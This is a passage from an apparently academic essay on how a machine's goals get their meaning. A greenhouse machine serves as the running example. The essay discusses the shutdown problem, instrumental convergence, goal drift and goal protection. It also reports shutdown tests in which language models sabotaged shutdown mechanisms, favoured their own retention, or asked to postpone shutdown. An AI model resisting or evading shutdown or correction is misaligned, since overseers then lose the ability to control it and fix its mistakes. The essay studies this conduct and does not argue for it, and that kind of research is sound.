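The 2023 paper also describes an agent called ACE, which trained on levels with the coin at the right end and then continued learning on new levels without reward information. In one situation where the standard agent stayed stuck, ACE went back for the coin. Both agents had trained with the coin at the right, so what an agent pursues depends on the learning algorithm as well as the record of rewards.

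### What interpretability could show

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a neural network do and how they affect one another. In CoinRun, they might find a state that responds to the end of the level and drives the agent towards it, but no similar state for the coin. The designers could then predict the failure before they moved the coin.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that this kind of work can help settle what a network represents, because it can identify the states that carry content and the parts of the network that use them. Correlations alone can't do this, because of the disjunction problem. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which proved that larger models allow more chance correlations. Many of the reported similarities between different models' activations disappeared when the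 study corrected for this.

Interventions are stronger evidence. Williams describes an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues extracted the change in activations that took a model from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it to the activations for other countries. With "China", the model then produced "Beijing". Adding the change had no effect in 37% of cases, so the change was at best part of the mechanism, but the experiment shows that the model used the relation between countries and their capitals and didn't merely contain it.

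If a network's function depends on its history, even a complete account of its mechanism would leave out its function. CoinRun provides a less far-fetched example of this than Swampman. Suppose one team rewards its agent for touching the coin and another rewards its agent for reaching the end, and in every training level the two happen at the same moment. If both teams use the same starting weights and the same random choices, they will produce identical networks, and inspecting the weights could not tell us which team trained an agent. Yet on Millikan's theory, an agent that runs past a coin is malfunctioning if the first team trained it and doing what it is supposed to do if the second team did.

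Interpretability researchers can recover part of the history if developers save copies of the network during training. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. At first the network memorised its examples and did badly on new ones. By about 10,000 passes through the data, it had developed a general method that maps numbers onto a circle, and it then lost the memorised answers. Researchers could disable a state in each saved copy and measure how much the loss rose, which would show what the state contributed while training kept it in place.

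The two CoinRun teams' saved copies would also be identical, though, so we would need to know what each team rewarded to tell their agents apart. Someone who downloads a network without its training records can find out what it does, and perhaps which inner state makes it do that. But on a historical theory, they may not be able to find out what that state is for.

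## Whether meaning based on survival makes survival the goal

If a machine's inner states have meaning only because they help it survive, then survival seems to be its ultimate goal. The machine would then have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Whether this objection is fair depends on why the machine would value its own existence.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines final goals as ends that an agent values for their own sake, and instrumental goals as those that are useful for achieving other goals. Self-preservation is a final goal if the agent values its continued existence for its own sake, and an instrumental goal if the agent wants to continue existing because that helps it achieve something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026), thinks that agents with no intrinsic concern for their own survival would still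 often care about it as a means to their other goals.

### Switching off the greenhouse machine

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains that the philosopher Elliott Thornley models the problem with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it itself.

Suppose that in January the grower thinks about switching off the greenhouse machine. The chance that the off button will be pressed is 50% if the machine leaves it alone, 10% if the machine blocks it, and 90% if the machine tries to press it. The tomatoes have a 90% chance of surviving the winter with the machine on and a 30% chance with it off. But if the grower has a better machine ready to take over, the tomatoes have a 95% chance with the old one off.

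| What the machine does | Plants live, no replacement | Plants live, better replacement | Machine stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 60% | 92.5% | 50% |
| Blocks the button | 84% | 90.5% | 90% |
| Presses the button | 36% | 94.5% | 10% |

A machine whose only goal is to keep the plants alive blocks its off button when nothing will replace it, but presses the button itself when a better machine is ready. After the last frost, when the plants no longer need heating, it has no reason to do either. If staying on is itself the goal, the machine always blocks the button, even in summer or when the greenhouse is empty.

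Final self-preservation is therefore harder to deal with, because nothing the grower does for the plants will remove the machine's reason to resist. But instrumental self-preservation can also do harm. In the first column, the machine overrides the grower, even though the grower may have noticed that the machine's wiring is about to catch fire.

### An inner estimate of fitness

*How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized* (van Hateren, 2015) makes the most direct argument from meaning to self-interest. It begins with true fitness, $f_{\text{true}}$, the rate at which an organism can expect to reproduce, in offspring per unit of time. This rate depends on both the organism and its surroundings. It falls when food is scarce, recovers when food is plentiful and drops to zero when the organism dies. If organisms reproduce with small changes and compete for limited resources,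 natural selection tends to raise true fitness, although no organism needs to have that as a goal.

Van Hateren adds that an organism also contains its own estimate of its fitness, $f_{\text{est}}$. The estimate controls how much the organism changes at random, either within its lifetime through learning or from one generation to the next:

$$\text{variance of random change} \sim \frac{1}{f_{\text{est}}}$$

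Greenhouse machines that build copies of themselves could adjust their target temperatures at random. If the variance of these changes is exactly $1/f_{\text{est}}$, a machine whose internal estimate is four copies a year changes its target by about half a degree at a time, and one whose estimate is a copy every four years changes it by about two degrees. A machine therefore stays close to a setting that works and moves further from one that fails. Most big changes make things worse, but the few machines that find a good setting multiply exponentially, which makes up for the many failures. Van Hateren reports that the mechanism works in evolutionary simulations. It applies only to changes whose effects the organism can't foresee, because otherwise the organism can choose the better option.

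This resembles Ashby's ultrastable systems, which also change when things go wrong. But in van Hateren's theory, the signal that something is wrong has to track reproduction, which is what gives it meaning. Processes inside the organism produce an estimate of its fitness, and nothing forces this estimate to match its true fitness, which depends on events in the world. But organisms with a better estimate outcompete those with a poor one, which change at the wrong times. The estimate is therefore about fitness, even though it may be inaccurate and different organisms may arrive at it in different ways.

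The parts of the estimate get their meaning from the whole. An animal might combine several signs into one inner factor for danger, because danger lowers the rate at which it can expect to reproduce. If animals of the same species warn one another, they benefit from using roughly the same factor, and it can become a shared symbol. On this theory, a factor may also refer to something that doesn't exist, as it would if a machine included the amount of caloric in its estimate. That explains how the machine could be wrong about caloric, but not what should replace it.

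Van Hateren also calls a high estimate of fitness the agent's ultimate goal, which all its other goals serve. Strictly speaking, this makes reproduction the goal and survival a means to it. The claim is questionable, because he also says that the estimate is implicit in processes throughout the organism rather than being a single variable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a different account of how evolution spreads fitness through the body, in which humans and other evolved agents have no single utility function, only an immense variety of "vicarious selectors", or stand-ins for fitness. Hunger would be one example. An animal guided by many such stand-ins may behave as if it wanted to reproduce as fast as possible, but only while its circumstances resemble those of its ancestors. In other circumstances its behaviour may no longer fit that goal, as with Papineau's example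 of people who go on eating chocolate.

### Van Hateren's dilemma

Researchers in evolutionary robotics already choose goals for machines that evolve, for example by letting the robots that cross a surface fastest have the most offspring. Van Hateren says these robots lack an inner estimate of fitness, so their symbols have only the meaning that people give them.

Designers could instead build machines that gather their own materials, reproduce on their own and estimate their own fitness. If van Hateren is right, these machines' symbols would mean something to the machines themselves. But the machines would sometimes multiply out of control and compete with people for resources, and they could drop any task when another served their reproduction better. He considers these compelling reasons not to build such machines.

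The obvious compromise is to replace the machine's inner estimate of fitness with an estimate of how well it meets a goal people have chosen, which he calls $g_{\text{est}}$. In the greenhouse, this could estimate how warm the plants are, and the machine would change its settings less the warmer they were. But successful machines still have to multiply, and if they do this on their own, their rate of reproduction probably has little to do with the plants' warmth. The estimate then no longer tracks fitness, so the machine's symbols lose the link that gave them meaning.

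The chosen goal is also part of the machine, so learning and mutation can change it. Machines whose estimates happen to track reproduction more closely leave more copies, and over time $g_{\text{est}}$ turns back into $f_{\text{est}}$. Van Hateren expects this to happen faster in intelligent agents, because intelligence requires an agent to keep changing its sub-goals. Designers might prevent the drift by isolating the goal from everything the machine learns. He doubts that they could maintain this isolation, and thinks it might stop the machines from developing shared symbols.

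The claim about broken meaning depends on accepting van Hateren's theory. Millikan and Papineau can say that a temperature register has content because earlier registers helped to keep plants warm. They don't require the machine to estimate its own fitness or to reproduce without help. Even on van Hateren's theory, the link breaks only if keeping plants warm no longer predicts reproduction. If the grower makes all the copies, and copies only machines that keep plants warm, then warmth is a good guide to fitness. Van Hateren allows for such control and compares it to animal husbandry, but expects agents intelligent enough to reason with symbols to resist it.

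The claim about drift doesn't depend on any theory of meaning. Suppose that one in every thousand self-copying machines has a mutated goal, so that it spends less energy on heating and makes 10% more copies per generation. If $x_t$ is the mutants' share of all machines after $t$ generations, then

$$\frac{x_t}{1-x_t} = 1.1^{\,t}\,\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}$$

The mutants make up about 10% of the machines after 50 generations and 93% after 100. This happens even if none of them wants more copies of itself.

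But the calculation applies only to machines that reproduce and pass on their differences. A single machine that never copies itself has no descendants to replace it, and perfect copying produces no mutants. The drift also depends on competition. If there were room for every machine, the original ones would become a small minority but would keep heating greenhouses. Most of the danger from the drift therefore comes from letting machines reproduce on their own, which a designer can refuse to do whichever theory of meaning is correct.

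### Why survivors needn't aim at survival

Freestone, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that survival comes first even without such a theory. Freestone reasons that anything that fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear, so the only goals we find in the world belong to things that perpetuate themselves, and those goals exist because they helped those things persist. Freestone therefore thinks the usual worry, that an AI with a task such as managing somebody's schedule will protect itself in order to carry out the task, reverses the relationship between goals and survival.

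Freestone's example is a bacterium that lives inside the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. Each bacterium releases a small amount of a signalling protein. In open water the protein drifts away, but inside the crowded light organ it builds up until it triggers a detector in each cell, and the cells start to glow. The glow hides the squid's outline from predators below, and the squid feeds the bacteria sugar. Freestone says it would be strange to think of the bacteria's survival as a by-product of their glowing.

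He concedes that his argument is tautological, since it amounts to saying that the things that last are the ones we find. He also says that evolved goals aren't explicit or deliberate, and that we are safe from rogue AI as long as its tasks are unrelated to its own survival and reproduction.

The tautology is true, but we can't infer from it what the survivors aim at. Hard boulders outlast soft ones without trying to. The bacteria's detector exists because it helped earlier bacteria survive, but it responds to a protein and turns on a light, and nothing in the cell has to represent survival. Shea's reason for leaving "the machine stays in service" out of the greenhouse machine's goal applies here too.

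Selection for staying in service can work against wanting to stay in service. If the grower has to fight a machine to reach its switch, he or she will probably scrap it rather than copy it. A machine that turns off when asked could stay in service for decades. Human control over copying would then favour machines that accept shutdown, or at least accept it while somebody is watching. That protection disappears if the machines can make copies without the grower.

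Another version of the persistence argument doesn't require whole machines to reproduce. A self-sufficient machine has to keep learning and replacing its worn parts, and replacements are never perfect copies. Its actions also have side effects it can't fully predict, some of which change its code or hardware. Over a long enough time, the changes that remain are those that help the machinery persist. So even a goal that survives every change of ontology might not keep the machine safe.

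One reply is that a capable machine could correct its own errors. This is easy for stored data. Suppose a machine keeps three copies of its goal, and each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a particular bit wrong. If the machine goes by the majority, the chance of an error in that bit falls to about three in a trillion. But the machine also has to change its other parts to learn, and even if the stored goal stays intact, those parts may stop using it in the same way. The argument therefore gives a good reason to doubt promises of permanent safety. It doesn't show that the changes will together make survival the machine's goal, because many changes that help a machine last, such as a tougher casing, have nothing to do with its goals.

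### Existence as a means to other goals

In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any efficient goal-directed system would try to avoid shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists this as one of four drives in his theory. The others are to become more efficient, protect the goal from change and acquire resources. Nobody has to program these drives, because a system that stops working makes no further progress towards its goal. Bostrom generalised the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, including self-preservation, because they would help to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use a similar idea when they defend viability as something that nearly all utility functions have in common.

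This is a good reason to worry about shutdown, but giving up functional grounding wouldn't remove it, because it applies just as much to goals written in labels. If the grower types in "plenty of caloric", the machine can't release any caloric while it is off, so it has the same instrumental reason to resist being switched off. Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button shows that, given some assumptions about rational choice, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent's goal gets its content.

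The reason may also be weaker than it looks. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that an agent isn't necessarily likely to pursue something just because it would help the agent achieve a goal. Money would help people with many of their goals, but they don't sacrifice everything else to get it. Thorstad makes a similar point about shutdown. An agent may have several final goals, including respect for what people want, and self-preservation can help with one of them while harming another.

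For example, suppose that the machine in the table values living plants at 1 and also counts overriding the grower as a loss of 0.3. With no replacement ready, blocking the button is now worth 0.84 − 0.3 = 0.54, which is less than the 0.60 it gets by leaving the button alone. Thornley rules this out by assuming that his agents care only about the results, not about whether they have tampered with the button. Thorstad's counterexample is his dog, which would prefer to eat something disgusting it has picked up but drops it when he asks. Somebody still has to give the machine the goal of not overriding the grower and make it strong enough. With a loss of only 0.2, blocking the button would be worth 0.64, and the machine would still block it.

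None of this makes survival a final goal, but a designer can make it one directly. Man and colleagues come close with their homeostatic network. They contrast it with systems that maximise an arbitrary reward, and write that "the object of the game is simply to keep playing the game". If a future greenhouse machine worked like this, it would choose its actions by the last column of the table.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory doesn't have to make survival the machine's goal. An observer can work out which of a bird's memories keep it alive without changing what the bird wants. Likewise, a designer could use viability to determine what the thermometer register describes, and take the machine's goal from somewhere else. But if the designer uses viability to determine what the goal is about, the charge is correct and the machine's final goal is its own survival, because self-maintenance is the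 only goal the theory offers.

### Whether an agent must protect its goal

Van Hateren expects intelligence to speed up the drift away from a chosen goal. Omohundro's argument suggests the opposite. An intelligent machine whose goal is to keep plants warm can foresee that a later version of itself with a different goal might let them freeze. It would then have a reason to isolate its goal from learning, so the designers might not have to.

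*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. The paper distinguishes means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has.

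In the LessWrong thread *a timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic adapts an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and doesn't paint on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. According to Southan and colleagues, she is never irrational about her means.

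The critic replies that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be painted unless she keeps that goal. The paper's answer is that abandoning a goal can't make an agent fail at it while the agent still has the goal, since the failure comes only afterwards. But the critic objects that Marian declines a means to her goal now, not that she fails later, and this seems the stronger position for any agent that cares about the future.

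Another commenter shows what is at stake with two ways of adding up value over time:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_{t_0}(s_t)\Big] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V_{t_0}$ is the agent's present way of valuing states, and $V_t$ is its way of valuing them at time $t$. An agent that maximises the sum on the left judges the whole future by its present goal, so it normally protects that goal. An agent that maximises the sum on the right has an incentive to change its goal to one that is very easy to satisfy, such as keeping the greenhouse at any temperature at all.

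In the thread, one of the paper's authors says that it targets a narrow claim. The paper doesn't predict that agents will drop their goals, and it accepts that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it. Designers may also build agents of the first kind for other reasons. The paper therefore weakens the claim that every rational agent must guard its goal, but gives little reason to expect that a particular machine won't guard its own. A machine that does guard its goal still has to work out which upgrades would preserve it.

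### Shutdown tests on language models

Neither the meaning nor the training of current language models depends on the models keeping themselves in existence, so we can study them to see how much resistance to shutdown can arise without a goal based on viability.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports an experiment from 2025 on a model called Gemini 2.5 Pro. It followed up a test by Palisade Research, in which models solving a series of maths problems learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some of them sabotaged the shutdown mechanism. In the follow-up, the researchers counted the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem straight away. They ran each version 1,000 times:

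- With no advance instruction about shutdown, the model complied 7% of the time.
- When the instructions said that it might get a shutdown message and must comply, it complied 84% of the time.
- When they made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths, it complied every time.
- When they added that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped, it still complied every time.
- When the shutdown request came only after it had finished the maths, it complied every time, even with the original instructions.

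The last two results are the most useful for distinguishing final from instrumental self-preservation. A model that valued its existence for its own sake should have objected most to being wiped and kept resisting after it finished its task. This model did neither, so it probably resisted earlier in order to finish the maths. However, its reasoning showed that it often suspected a test, so it may not have believed the threat.

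The researchers blamed ambiguous instructions. A commenter thought it more likely that the model did see shutdown as an obstacle to its goal but gave more weight to a clear order. One of the researchers replied that this was narrow instrumental reasoning about a single task, not evidence of a general tendency to stay on. Both explanations are instrumental, and neither requires a drive to survive. According to Thorstad, a clear instruction to allow shutdown in Palisade's own follow-up cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4.

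*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tested for a bias that might not show up when models are asked about it. In 1,000 made-up scenarios, 23 models decided whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model made each decision twice, once in the role of the existing system and once as its proposed replacement. The researchers counted self-preservation when a model chose to keep the existing system in the first role and to replace it in the second. Most models did this in more than 40% of cases, and rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

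These rates show that many models don't judge such decisions impartially, but a wish to survive is only one possible reason. A model that argued for whichever side it was assigned would get the highest possible score. The bias fell when the researchers described the successor as a continuation of the model, but that fits either explanation, because this description makes the two sides less distinct. The bias also fell when models had more time to reason, so it may be partly due to carelessness.

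*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger and more recent test. The researchers took recorded sessions of AI agents doing software work, cut them off at various points and inserted a request to shut down. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, which could check a digital signature to see whether the request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of tests based on two standard sets of tasks, and in 1.4% of tests based on sessions with real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on one of the standard sets. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of tests from each of the three sources.

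Without the signature check, Fable 5's rate on one set rose from zero to 23%. This may not reflect self-preservation, because an agent should ignore a fake request. When the researchers hid shutdown requests in files that the agents had to read, Fable 5 wrongly stopped in 1 of 32 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 26.

The reasons models gave for continuing mostly concerned the task or doubts about the request. Putting the task first accounted for 12% to 26% of refusals, depending on the set. In one case, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine but asked to postpone the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but they are what we would expect from instrumental self-preservation in systems whose goals come from ordinary instructions.

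Biyani and colleagues tested only goals the models received during the session, so their results don't cover goals a model might have acquired in training. They also measured only what an agent does once a shutdown request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

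## Grounding a machine's goals in the needs of others

If a machine takes its goal from its own viability, its goal is to survive. A designer who wants functional grounding without a survival goal has to find the function somewhere else. It could come from the people who made the machine, the plants or people it looks after, feelings it has on their behalf, or a language it shares with them.

### Functions that come from makers and users

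A can opener has a function because people made it to open cans and use it that way. This function doesn't depend on whether it helps the can opener survive. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, applies the same idea to AI using Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. A natural thing has a source of change within itself, as an acorn does when it grows into an oak. A wooden bed can burn because it is wood, but it is a bed because somebody arranged the wood for sleeping on and people keep using it for that. In Fourie's view, AI systems likewise get their ends from design, training and use, and talk of what they "pursue" only describes how they function.

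On this account, the greenhouse machine's function is to keep tomatoes alive because that is what the grower uses it for. No change in the machine's ontology can alter that function, because it depends on the grower's purposes and not on the machine's model of the world.

For the same reason, the function may not guide the machine at all. Suppose the grower sells the machine to a neighbour who uses it to dry laundry. Its function changes as soon as the neighbour plugs it in, but its control state still contains the 18 °C figure, and it behaves as before. The neighbour can now complain that the laundry is damp, because the machine's function is to dry it. To make the machine do better, somebody has to reprogram it or reward it for dry laundry, and then we have to ask again which effect the new control state is about.

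A designer could instead give the machine the goal of serving its purpose. The machine would then have to find out what that purpose is, and there may be no single answer. Fourie points out that AI systems have levels: hardware supports a trained model, the model supports a service, and an institution runs the service. People may impose a different purpose at each level. The greenhouse machine's manufacturer may have trained it to save fuel, while a supermarket that leases the greenhouse wants ripe tomatoes by March and the grower wants healthy plants. On a very cold night, these purposes require different amounts of heat.

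Self-preservation can also return as a means to another end. Aristotle used the term hypothetical necessity for what an end requires, as a house requires bricks and beams. Fourie argues that when people impose an end on an AI system that operates for a long time, acquiring resources and staying in operation can become necessary in the same way. Similar behaviour can arise by accident, as when someone goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet a person who owes them money. In either case, Fourie thinks designers can't remove these tendencies the way they would remove bugs and should manage them, for example by shortening the period over which a system plans.

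"Necessary" is too strong for the greenhouse, because the tomatoes sometimes survive without the machine, and any other heater could supply the heat they need. A grower who keeps a spare heater gives the machine less reason to stay on without changing its goal. Shorter planning would also help, because a machine that plans one night at a time has no reason to avoid being switched off next week. However, it will also burn the last of its fuel tonight even when the forecast for tomorrow is much colder.

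### Measuring the plants' viability

Kolchinsky and Wolpert ask what a system's information does for that same system. We could use their method to ask what the machine's information does for the tomato plants, though they don't propose this variation on their theory. They come closest in one sentence about future work, which mentions a person with an artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood glucose and delivers insulin. In that example, the person is the system, the device is part of the environment, and information flowing from the person to the device helps keep the person alive.

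In the variation, we scramble the match between the machine and its surroundings as before, but we compare the later states of the plants, $Z$:

$$\Delta V_Z = V(p_{Z_\tau}) - V(\hat p^{\,\text{full}}_{Z_\tau})$$

Let $V$ be the probability that the plants are alive. Suppose that half of all nights are freezing, that one freezing night without heat kills the plants, and that heating on a mild night does no harm. A machine that heats only on freezing nights keeps the plants alive. If we scramble its information, it heats on a random half of the nights, and the plants have a 25% chance of dying on any one night. The information is therefore worth 25 percentage points a night, whatever the grower plans to do with the machine. The temperature register keeps its meaning even if the grower has already decided to replace every machine in spring, whereas under the original definition it could lose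 its meaning in that case.

Measuring the plants' viability doesn't give the machine a goal, so the designer still has to build it to choose actions that keep viability high. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's objection to goals assigned from outside applies here, but a grower who wants both live tomatoes and a machine that accepts shutdown may not mind. The machine has no reason to stay on except to keep the plants alive, and it would switch itself off if a better machine were ready to replace it.

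A bigger problem is that being alive is not the same as doing well, and this matters most when the machine looks after people. If viability is defined as negative entropy, a machine can raise a person's viability by locking them in one room. When a person is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 places at noon, that uncertainty alone adds 10 bits to their entropy, and locking them in removes all 10.

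Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention another definition, the probability that a system is in its "viability set", the states in which it can go on maintaining itself. A person can be alive in any of the 1,024 places, so locking them up no longer improves the score by itself. But the machine would still do it if it made an accident slightly less likely, and it would not prefer a healthy person to one barely alive in a hospital bed. Somebody also has to specify the set, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider extremely difficult even for *E. coli*. If the designers narrow it to states in which people fare well, they have to define faring well, and that means writing an ordinary utility function in the concepts of their own ontology.

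The choice of timescale is also a problem. Over a week, the machine's information that a person smokes makes almost no difference to that person's survival. Over 120 years, almost everyone alive today will die whatever the machine does, so almost none of its information about them has any value. A designer could add up viability over many timescales, but would then have to decide how much weight to give each one.

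The label problem also returns, because somebody has to say whose viability counts. The blight and the aphids in the greenhouse keep themselves alive too, and the definition doesn't distinguish the tomatoes from them. The grower has to pick out the tomatoes, and the machine has to find the same plants in each new model it adopts. The method helps somewhat, because under any theory of matter a plant is something that keeps its structure by taking in light and water. A machine could therefore list self-maintaining things without relying on old labels, but it couldn't tell from the list which ones the grower cares about.

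Grounding a machine's goals in people's needs replaces the difficulty of defining where the machine ends with the difficulty of defining where a person ends, and mistakes about people are much more serious. If the designers define a person as a living human body, the machine will ignore a mind that somebody has copied into a computer. If they define a person by memories and character, the machine might accept a good simulation as a replacement and let the original die.

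### Machines that feel for others

Researchers often treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) ask "whose goals?" They want machines to have self-preservation as a goal of their own, and something like feelings to evaluate what they do. The objection that functional grounding makes survival the goal is therefore true of their proposal, and they intend it to be. Man and colleagues later summarised their remedy as giving the machines still more feelings, so that the machines can understand the self-interest of others.

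One early response was that giving AI a survival instinct creates a danger that the proposal then has to remove. SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) calls the proposal interesting, but says AI had not been much of a worry precisely because it would have no such instinct.

Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Man and Damasio, think that leaving out feelings is the greater danger. They argue that existing work on artificial empathy encourages sociopathic behaviour because it concentrates on recognising or displaying emotions. They believe only a machine that is itself vulnerable can have full empathy.

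In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested part of this idea in simulations inspired by capuchin monkeys, which share food through a mesh. One agent has food and its partner has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. The agent with food can eat it or pass it to its partner, and the run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row. Each agent has a "drive" $D$, which is larger when its energy is low, and the agent with food learns from a reward it gets whenever its drive falls.

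Yoshida and Man compared four versions of this agent. One ignored its partner, and another could see its partner's energy level. A third couldn't see it, but its drive also included its partner's:

$$D = D_{\text{self}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

The last version had both the view and the shared drive. Only the two versions with the shared drive learned to keep the partner alive. The agent with only the shared drive passed food very often, whether or not its partner needed it, while the agent that also had the view passed food more selectively when its partner was low.

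In a harder version, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to its partner at the other end. It could no longer read its partner's energy directly and saw only an "expression", five numbers that a fixed network computed from that energy. Both agents had the same network, so the agent could learn to decode its own expression and then apply the decoder to its partner's. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived.

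| What the agent had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the raw expression | 356 | 368 |
| Sight of the decoded expression | 342 | 295 |
| Shared drive only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Shared drive and raw expression | 2,625 | 1,125 |
| Shared drive and decoded expression | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Even an untrained decoder helped when the drive was shared, though its results varied widely. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and can't yet explain it.

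The main result is less surprising than it looks, because Yoshida and Man show before running any experiments that an agent whose reward depends only on its own energy always does best by eating. Seeing that its partner is hungry gives it no reason to pass the food. The shared drive gives it one by adding the partner's need to its goal. So the experiment shows that an agent helps when its designers make helping part of its goal, but it doesn't show that the agent must be vulnerable itself. An agent whose reward depends only on its partner's need would be an informative control, but Yoshida and Man didn't test one.

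Psychology gives some reason to think that such an agent would help. *Tool or Companion?* (2026) separates sharing another person's emotions from understanding them, and says that the motivation to help can follow from either. Some people would also prefer a robot that understands people's states but has no feelings of its own, a preference expressed in seven responses (8.3%) in *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* (2025). Such a robot would also need a goal of helping, but nothing in the simulations suggests that it would need to fear for itself.

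The shared drive also keeps the machine's own survival as a final goal. Suppose switching the machine off would raise its own drive by 3 and lower the grower's by 4. With a weight of 0.5 on the grower's drive, the machine's total drive rises by 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so it resists. It would accept shutdown only with a weight above 0.75. As the designer increases the weight, the machine's own needs matter less, until it is nearly the same as a machine that cares only about somebody else's viability.

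Another problem is that the machine responds to what it infers about others, and it could change that inference without helping anyone. In the simulations, an agent's energy always determined its expression, so feeding it was the only way to make it look well fed. A machine that looks after people could use drugs to make them look content, or stop looking at them so that it no longer detects their needs.

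An agent's ability to decode others' feelings from its own also depends on being built like them. Yoshida and Man gave both agents identical expression networks to represent two animals of the same species. The greenhouse machine doesn't wilt, so it can't learn from its own case what wilting means for a tomato. The risk is subtler with people, because a machine that treats hunger as a low battery may be right often enough that nobody notices where the comparison fails.

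Some critics doubt that artificial empathy is real empathy. *The compassion illusion* (2025) describes systems that choose a type of response based on an emotion's intensity and the conversation's context, without really understanding feelings. This is a reasonable complaint about a chatbot that offers comfort, but a machine's goal depends more on how it acts on its reading of a person than on whether it feels anything when it makes that reading.

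If the machine does feel something, the objection is moral. *Artificial consciousness* describes a robot design by Asada that simulates pain so that the robot can catch the emotions of others. It also reports a call for a moratorium on artificial consciousness until 2050, because such machines might suffer. Owners would have a new reason not to switch off a machine that could suffer, which is at odds with the proposal's aim of making self-preserving machines safe.

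### A language shared with machines

Demski's version of teleosemantics suggests a way to ground meaning that doesn't depend on anyone's survival. In his view, people who share a language act partly as a single agent building a common picture of the world. They keep words meaningful by catching lies and correcting one another's usage, even when this seems pedantic. Demski thinks one way to approach AI transparency is to ask how AIs could join this community.

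Van Hateren expects something similar among animals that warn one another, since they gain from dropping signs of danger that don't help. He cites work by Steels in which robots communicating about coloured samples settled on stable meanings for their symbols. So the basic mechanism doesn't require the machines to reproduce or protect themselves.

A shared language works well for the original puzzle. After physicists gave up caloric, people still called the same rooms and days "warm". If the greenhouse machine takes "warm" to mean whatever competent speakers mean by it, it can likewise change its theory of heat and keep the word's meaning. It can also get help with new cases. When the infrared lamp first makes the leaves and the air differ in temperature, the grower can tell the machine that a night with frozen leaves doesn't count as warm enough, which it couldn't learn from a fixed record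 of past winters.

But this kind of correction fixes only the mistakes that speakers notice. Eighteenth-century physicists corrected each other's use of "caloric", a word for something that didn't exist.

What a community agrees on also depends on who adjusts. If a grower calls air warm from 18 °C, nine machines call it warm from 15 °C, and each keeps moving a little towards the group's average, all ten end up at 15.3 °C. They then agree, but the tomatoes are nearly three degrees colder than the grower originally wanted. If the grower refuses to move, all ten end up at 18 °C. So when machines produce most of the talk, the community needs a rule about whose usage has authority, and mutual correction doesn't supply one.

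A machine can understand a word without wanting what it describes. A burglar and a homeowner mean the same thing by "locked", but only the homeowner wants the door locked. Demski's definition doesn't yet cover desires, though he notes that members of a linguistic community give each other reasons for actions as well as beliefs, and enforce norms about both. A machine that responded to such reasons would do more than speak correctly. Whether it responds to them depends on how its designers built and trained it, so specifying a goal in the shared language doesn't ensure that the machine will adopt it.

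### Goals that resist correction

A borrowed function gives a machine no way to keep its goal, so anyone who can reprogram the machine can change what it pursues. Under the other approaches, the machine could protect its goal, or its community could restore it. But these safeguards also make a wrong goal harder to correct.

Suppose the greenhouse machine has a target of 18 °C and a repair rule that removes half of any departure from it each day. An intruder who wants to spoil the crop sets the target to 16 °C. The next day it is 17 °C, then 17.5 °C, and after a week it is within 0.02 degrees of 18 °C. If the grower instead sets the target to 16 °C to save the plants from blight, the rule reverses that change at the same rate, because it takes no account of why the target was changed. Goertzel's goals that grow back after deletion have the same problem.

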